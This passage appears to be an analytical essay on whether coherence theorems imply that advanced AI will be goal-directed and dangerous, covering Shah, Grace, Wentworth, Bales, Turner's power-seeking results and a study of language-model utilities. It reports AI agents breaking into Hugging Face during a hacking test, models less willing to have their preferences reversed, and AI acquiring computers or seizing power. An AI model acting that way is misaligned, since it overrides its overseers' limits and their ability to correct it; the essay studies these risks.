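| After the first offer | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| After the second offer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| After the third offer | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent makes all three trades, it gets 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3. It gets 2 if it keeps the apple throughout, 1 if it stops after one trade, and 2 if it stops after two. So the agent was maximising utility by making all three trades, even though it seemed to be losing money.

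Preferences like these are often ordinary. In Grace (2021), *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an airline claims to have money-pumped a passenger who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The passenger has lost nothing, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris and then be at home.

The same trick works for any behaviour. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after every possible history. For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 whenever the agent does what the policy specifies and 0 otherwise, and no behaviour can score higher than following the policy. Shah discussed this construction in 2018, and others had given it before him.

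The recipe needs a small correction if the agent's life can end, as one of its earlier authors pointed out. Suppose the policy leads a robot to switch itself off after ten steps, scoring 10 in total. The robot would score more if it disobeyed once, stayed on and then followed the policy for another 90 steps. The solution is to give the robot no points from the moment it first disobeys.

Despite the recipe, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still matters for an agent with preferences over lotteries, because it gives us a short description of those preferences. As Shah explains, we can describe an agent's choices among 500 outcomes with 124,750 separate comparisons or, if they are transitive, with one ranking. If the agent satisfies the axioms, 500 utilities are enough to describe all its choices between the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. The description is useful if the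 outcomes are things like receiving a kayak. But if every outcome is a complete history of the universe and we see only what the agent actually does, its choices never conflict.

Shah used this point to argue against inferring danger from coherence. A robot that twitches at random and an agent that always chooses the option labelled "A" both fit some utility function, and nobody can exploit either, but neither seems to be pursuing a goal. Adding that the agent is intelligent does not help, because a system could contain an excellent model of the world and still not use it to choose its actions. To conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, we need a further premise, such as that people will want to build goal-directed systems.

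Shah also tested the inference by imagining a world without chance, where the AI could predict everything perfectly. If coherence made AI dangerous, it should do so even there. But the axioms about lotteries would be irrelevant, leaving essentially only transitivity, which requires an agent that ranks A above B and B above C to rank A above C. It would be strange if we could deduce from this alone that a machine will seize power.

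A commenter replied that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. An AI could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training that rewards later outcomes would eliminate that preference. The commenter argued that agents that cared only about arbitrary local choices could not have carried out the attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

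Another participant answered that the argument now has two parts: training makes an AI care about outcomes, and a competent AI that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously. Shah objected to leaving out the first part. The attack is good evidence that these agents can choose actions for their later effects, but not that they satisfy completeness or independence. The prediction that AI will pursue goals is therefore better supported by facts about training than by the theorems.

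### Grace's reply

Grace accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, but she thinks Shah's argument shows less than people suppose, because a consideration can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also distinguishes between a system that looks coherent to an observer and one that is coherent given the preferences it actually has.

Grace imagines a creature called Alex that lies on the ground and twitches. An observer could say that Alex wants exactly those twitches. But suppose Alex has other preferences, and the twitching results from a conflict between them. If Alex can notice this and change itself, it has a reason to do so, and it will then behave differently. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other is arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars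 are standing still, but we should expect the second to drive off once the couple agrees.

The pressure can also come from outside the system. Suppose you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI assistant buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The assistant may be coherent by its own standards, but together you could have had the ball for $2 less, so you have a reason to change the assistant. Grace guesses that such corrections tend to make systems more goal-directed, and hence somewhat more dangerous.

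She does not claim to know how strong the effect is, but it cannot be overwhelming, because humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years. The argument also requires the system to have internal preferences, distinct from its tendencies to behave in certain ways, because without them Alex has no conflict to resolve.

Her point about probability seems correct, but Shah said that she was answering a claim he had not meant to make. His claim was that coherence arguments alone cannot establish that AI is dangerous, and a tendency of unknown strength does not establish it either. The direction of the tendency is also uncertain. Bales's AI with circular preferences had a reason to leave them as they were. An AI that does remove a conflict can do so in more than one way. Alex could resolve its own by coming to care about an outcome in the distant future, or by coming to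 want only to lie still.

### Values over the final state

John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) avoids triviality by limiting what the agent can care about. At each time step, the agent's action determines the next state with certainty, and only the final state has value.

Suppose that the agent can trade freely among an apple, a banana and a carrot at every step, but always keeps whatever it has. If it starts with the apple, it could trade for the banana, so keeping the apple is optimal only if the apple is worth at least as much as the banana. If it starts with the banana, the same reasoning implies that the banana is worth at least as much as the apple. The same argument applies to the carrot, so the agent's policy is optimal only if all three final states are equally valuable. With dated values like those in the earlier table, we could instead explain the policy by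 saying that the agent enjoys not trading.

The general proof uses backward induction. A state's value at any earlier time is the highest value that the agent can still reach from it:

V(S, t) = the highest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the agent can reach next from S.

Suppose the agent can move to either A or B from two different states, and it moves to A from one and to B from the other. If both moves are optimal, A and B must have equal value at that time, and so must the final states they lead to. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only when every final state has the same value. If the final states instead form two or more groups with no equalities between them, we can rank the groups by the agent's choices and assign them different values. For example, an agent that is inconsistent between apples and bananas but always chooses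 either of them over carrots fits the values 1, 1 and 0.

Wentworth argues that coherence is a nontrivial property when an agent is trying to influence something far in the future. He thinks critics who say that any system maximises some utility function usually ignore what the utilities are about. He also notes that the theorem doesn't assume traders or adversaries. This partly answers Bales's point that exploiters may be rare, because an agent that cares about a distant outcome can do badly without anyone exploiting it.

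A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objected that the theorem begins by assigning values to outcomes, when a coherence theorem should derive them from preferences. The objection is only half right, because the last step of the proof does derive values from choices, much as Afriat's theorem derives them from purchases. But that step allows only values on a single scale, so it assumes completeness. An agent with preferential gaps among the three items might also keep whichever item it had. The theorem correctly implies that no single scale with unequal values fits this agent, but the agent loses nothing by its own standards.

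The theorem also rules out less than it might seem to, because it concerns what an agent would do from every possible starting point, and an observer usually sees only one path. We can explain any single path by assigning a utility of 1 to the state in which it ended and 0 to all the others. Shah has agreed that saying an agent maximises expected utility is no longer empty if we know what the agent would have done in other circumstances. With software, we can often find this out by running the same system many times from different starting points.

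Wentworth calls the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. He expects the result to hold approximately for agents that are nearly optimal, and thinks it would be easy to let actions have chance outcomes. But the proof fails if the agent does not know which state it is in. The theorem also involves no lotteries, so it cannot support the independence axiom or show that an agent has probabilities.

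### What else a prediction needs

Bales thinks every informative version of the argument must limit the utilities we may attribute to an AI, and restricting values to the final state is one such limit. We also have to limit the credences we may attribute to it. Even if we know that a woman wants only to stay dry, we can explain why she threw her umbrella into a river by supposing that she thought umbrellas caused rain.

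One way to find realistic limits is to study current systems, assuming future ones will descend from them. Another is to argue that AI systems will have fairly simple utility functions, because these are easier to compute. The scope of the utilities also matters. If an AI gets one unit of utility for every chess game it wins, at any time and in any place, it can nearly always do better by surviving longer and acquiring more computers, much like Omohundro's robot. But a commenter on Shah's essay pointed out that chess programs became superhuman without trying to shut down other programs to free up computing power. Their goals and options were confined to the game.

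The researcher Alex Turner studied what optimal agents do if we choose their rewards at random. Imagine a junction where the left road leads to one final state and the right road leads to three. If we draw the value of each final state independently from the same distribution, the best state is on the right three times in four. Turner proved more generally that farsighted agents with most reward functions choose options that keep more final states within reach. An agent that prefers to twitch is possible but unusual. This makes Grace's point about probability precise. But developers do not choose rewards at random, as Turner acknowledges, so we can't predict what a particular AI will want from this result about what optimisation tends to favour.

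Once we know enough about an AI's goals to restrict its utility function, that knowledge may be more useful for predicting its behaviour than the fact that it maximises expected utility. Bales takes this suggestion seriously but would keep expected utility theory as one model among several, alongside game theory and less formal ideas about goals.

The language models that Mazeika and colleagues studied illustrate why the content of the utilities matters. The researchers rated outcomes by how much power each would give an AI and compared the ratings with each model's utilities. More capable models fitted expected utility theory better, but they were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. The models moderately favoured other kinds of power, regardless of capability. More capable models were also less willing to have their strongest preferences reversed in future, which is closer to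 what Omohundro predicted. The researchers caution that this does not show that the models actively resist such changes.
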